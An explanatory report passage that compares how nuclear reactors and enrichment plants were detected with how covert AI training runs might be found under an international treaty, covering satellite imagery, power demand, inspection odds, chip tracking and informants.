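Satellites can detect such discharges too. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, note that other researchers had found them in Landsat 5 images with a thermal resolution of only 120 metres. Ordinary photographs can be enough. Liu and Bermudez (2017), in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, spotted a plume of water, probably warm, at the reactor's cooling outlet on 22 January 2017 and concluded that the reactor was very likely running.

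The fission that heats a reactor also makes its plutonium. The American production reactors made 0.86 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. At that rate, a reactor that gave off 257 MW for 90 days would make about 20 kilograms, enough for two bombs. There is no such fixed rate for converting a data centre's heat into the amount of training it has done.

Even with a reactor, analysts could misjudge the power from the visible cooling equipment. Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* describes how the CIA studied a reactor near Tomsk after Soviet delegates showed a film of it in Geneva in 1958. Analysts matched the turbines in the film to Soviet engineering drawings, and compared the cooling towers with U-2 photographs from the year before. The towers could carry off 600 MW of heat and the turbines produced 100 MW of electricity, which implied a 700 MW reactor. But the U-2 photographs also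 showed a channel for discharging hot water. If the operators used it, the reactor could run at 1,700 MW with the same towers and turbines.

The reactor would make about 220 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation at the lower power and 530 kilograms at the higher. Zhang and von Hippel list a peak power between the two, 1,200 MW, for the reactor that started there in September 1958. Analysts who count a data centre's fans are similarly unsure how heavily the site is used, and they also have to find out what it is computing.

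### What inspectors look for when centrifuges leak too little

The gaseous-diffusion plants that the United States built in the 1940s and 1950s were as conspicuous as reactors. These plants enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, on the Oak Ridge plant, which covered 44 acres (18 hectares) under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

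Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, need little space or power. Kemp writes that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) concludes that nearly all states could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that detecting a secret programme is "enormously difficult".

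Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, explains why centrifuge plants are hard to detect. From above, they look like other industrial buildings in both visible and infrared light. Most of their pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas escapes. Kemp knew of no public method for detecting a plant from more than a few kilometres away.

He proposed looking for the plant's supplier instead. Centrifuges need uranium hexafluoride, which a separate conversion plant makes and handles above atmospheric pressure. When the gas leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air:

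UF₆ + 2H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4HF

The first product, uranyl fluoride, forms a fine dust that does not occur naturally. Kemp used leaks from one American plant of the 1960s to estimate that a conversion plant supplying material for one bomb a year would release about 10 grams of uranium hexafluoride a day. In his simulation, uranyl fluoride made up only about one part in a billion of the dust in city air 200 to 300 kilometres away. He could not identify a laboratory method certain to detect it in such dilute samples.

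*Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) reports that nobody had yet deployed a robust detection system. Kemp expected long-term verification to depend on other methods, partly because countermeasures were simple. In a 2018 interview for MIT News' *Explained*, he still hoped for cheap, solar-powered detectors that could stand around a country like small weather stations. But he said the most powerful insights into Iran's nuclear programme had come from traditional intelligence, not from the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections.

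A large enrichment programme would be harder to hide than a small one, though, because it would leave more traces. The Scientific American article calculated that a superpower would need about 100,000 centrifuges to make five tonnes of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for 200 bombs by the agency's measure of 25 kilograms each. According to the article, intelligence services would notice the effort of making and installing so many machines, even if satellites could not identify the plant.

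### Why the largest sites are easy to find

Large AI data centres are also easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. That many chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building that small. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

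The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The exact limit matters little for the 257 MW run, which is more than 25 times larger.

A large site also needs a power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and proposes searching the grid and private generation for such loads. It points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce power on this scale, so a government might be able to supply a secret site without using the grid.

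Governments can try to hide sites in other ways, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They consider 100,000 difficult to hide but not impossible. No published test covers a deliberately concealed site, so the disagreement is about what a determined state could do. The successes with open commercial sites do little to settle it.

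### Slow and scattered runs

An operator willing to wait can use a much smaller site. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete 10²⁷ operations in two years. They would draw about 32 MW, an eighth of the power of the 90-day run.

A run can be too slow to be worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose the useful computation available each day to a new project grows at a rate *g* per year. For a run that has to end on a fixed date and lasts *d* years, the total is proportional to

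d × e^(−gd)

This is largest when *d* is 1/*g*. At today's pace of improvement and spending, *g* is about 2.7 and the best length is about four and a half months. Parshall estimates that *g* would be about 0.49 under a treaty that slowed progress, making the best length about two years. A treaty could therefore make slow, inconspicuous runs more attractive.

A 32 MW site is still above the satellite limit. Its owner might hide it inside a larger industrial plant, but Parshall assumes that the plant would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips, or the increase would stand out. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, use that much power, so inspectors could visit them all.

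Splitting the work among many small sites is harder to counter. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every batch of data, so they need to be close together. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while and then exchanges updates with the others. Parshall considers sites with as few as 16 H100s, the largest group that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Including cooling, such a site draws about 26 kilowatts, roughly what 20 American homes use.

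If the chips had their own electricity meter, their steady demand would stand out, because most businesses use much less power at night. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had demand nearly as flat as that of AI chips. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. If the same share of those had flat demand, inspectors would have roughly 7,000 to check.

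Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and traced the difference. It cut the theft by more than 80 percent. This method would not detect an AI operator who paid for the electricity, because the meters would record it.

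Small groups of chips are hardest to find behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask 16 chips. If *k* of them hide chips and inspectors visit *n* sites out of *N* at random, the chance of missing every hidden group is about (1 − n/N)^k. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, inspectors need

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

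With 131 hidden groups, this comes to about 5,300 visits over two years. The table gives Parshall's results for runs of three sizes, assuming that memory does not limit the model and that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips.

| Operations in the run | Hidden sites of 16 chips | Inspections needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 |

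Larger runs take fewer inspections to detect, because finding any one site exposes the whole project. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. If operators can also hide small groups of chips in much larger businesses, the three figures for inspections needed rise to about 40,000, 6,750 and 800.

How well random inspections would work for a treaty therefore depends on the limit it sets. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban runs above 10²⁷ operations, and random inspections could enforce that limit. The MIRI draft sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations. By the same formula, a run just above that limit would need only two hidden sites, and finding one of them would take about 91,000 inspections a year.

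Parshall's results also apply only to a government searching its own territory, with meter readings it can trust and no private generators. They suggest that the United States could catch a company secretly training a large model within its borders. They are much weaker evidence that it could catch another government doing so, since that government could falsify the readings or refuse inspections.

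### Training inside a known data centre

A company that already runs a large data centre can train a forbidden model without hiding any chips. It can use some of them for training while the rest process users' requests, and a satellite image would look the same as if all of them were processing requests.

The best outside evidence would be the pattern of swings in the site's power demand. Parshall cites work by Tom Kimpson and colleagues (2026), who found that this pattern, measured at a data centre's own meter, can distinguish training from inference. The result is useful when an operator is not trying to hide anything, but operators can smooth the swings, so a steady load is no evidence that a site is not training.

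Parshall leaves it to inspectors to determine what declared data centres are doing. Plutonium plants that are allowed to run pose a similar problem for krypton monitoring.

### Chip records, inspections and informants

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips, much as Kemp wanted to start with the supply of uranium hexafluoride. Advanced chips come from very few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An international body could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a monitored data centre.

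Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for six of the 90-day runs at once.

A small error in the total becomes a large error in the remainder, as in the subtraction that gave the Soviet share of krypton-85. A 1 percent error in a total of 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, more than the 90-day run needs. Records of new chips would be more exact, but they would not show where existing chips had gone.

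Inspectors can learn more inside a known data centre than from outside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six layers of checks, some built into the chips, some attached to equipment around them and some that rely on people. The methods it analyses include recording traffic between the chips, rerunning parts of the declared work to see whether the results match, and using physical sensors to account for the computing a site has done. Power measurements are more useful inside because inspectors can compare them with the operator's records.

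Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals, including those from Baker's group and those in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Both groups would combine on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and a register of chip locations with satellite surveillance and protection for whistleblowers. Harack's group would also monitor electricity use. Overall, the eight sets give more attention to controlling known sites than to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

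How much detection an agreement needs depends on what a violator stands to gain. Parshall uses a standard rule from the theory of inspections, that cheating pays only if

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If a government values a secret model at nine times the penalty for getting caught, a chance of detection below 90 percent would not deter it. Random inspections can detect large runs at that rate in a cooperative country, but nobody has shown that they could do so in a hostile one.

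Informants could supply some of the missing evidence. The CIA learned from the fur hat that someone near Tomsk was enriching uranium, but not exactly where. A German tailor, a former prisoner of war who had worked nearby in 1949, provided the location. He had seen about 12,000 prisoners sent to build a fenced-off site, and his Russian supervisor had told him it would be an atomic plant. The CIA centred its U-2 target on the spot he described and found the plant there.

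A large data centre likewise needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom might talk. The 131 small sites in Parshall's middle example might need only one or two full-time technicians to maintain the chips, though electricians and the host businesses' staff could notice the unusual equipment.
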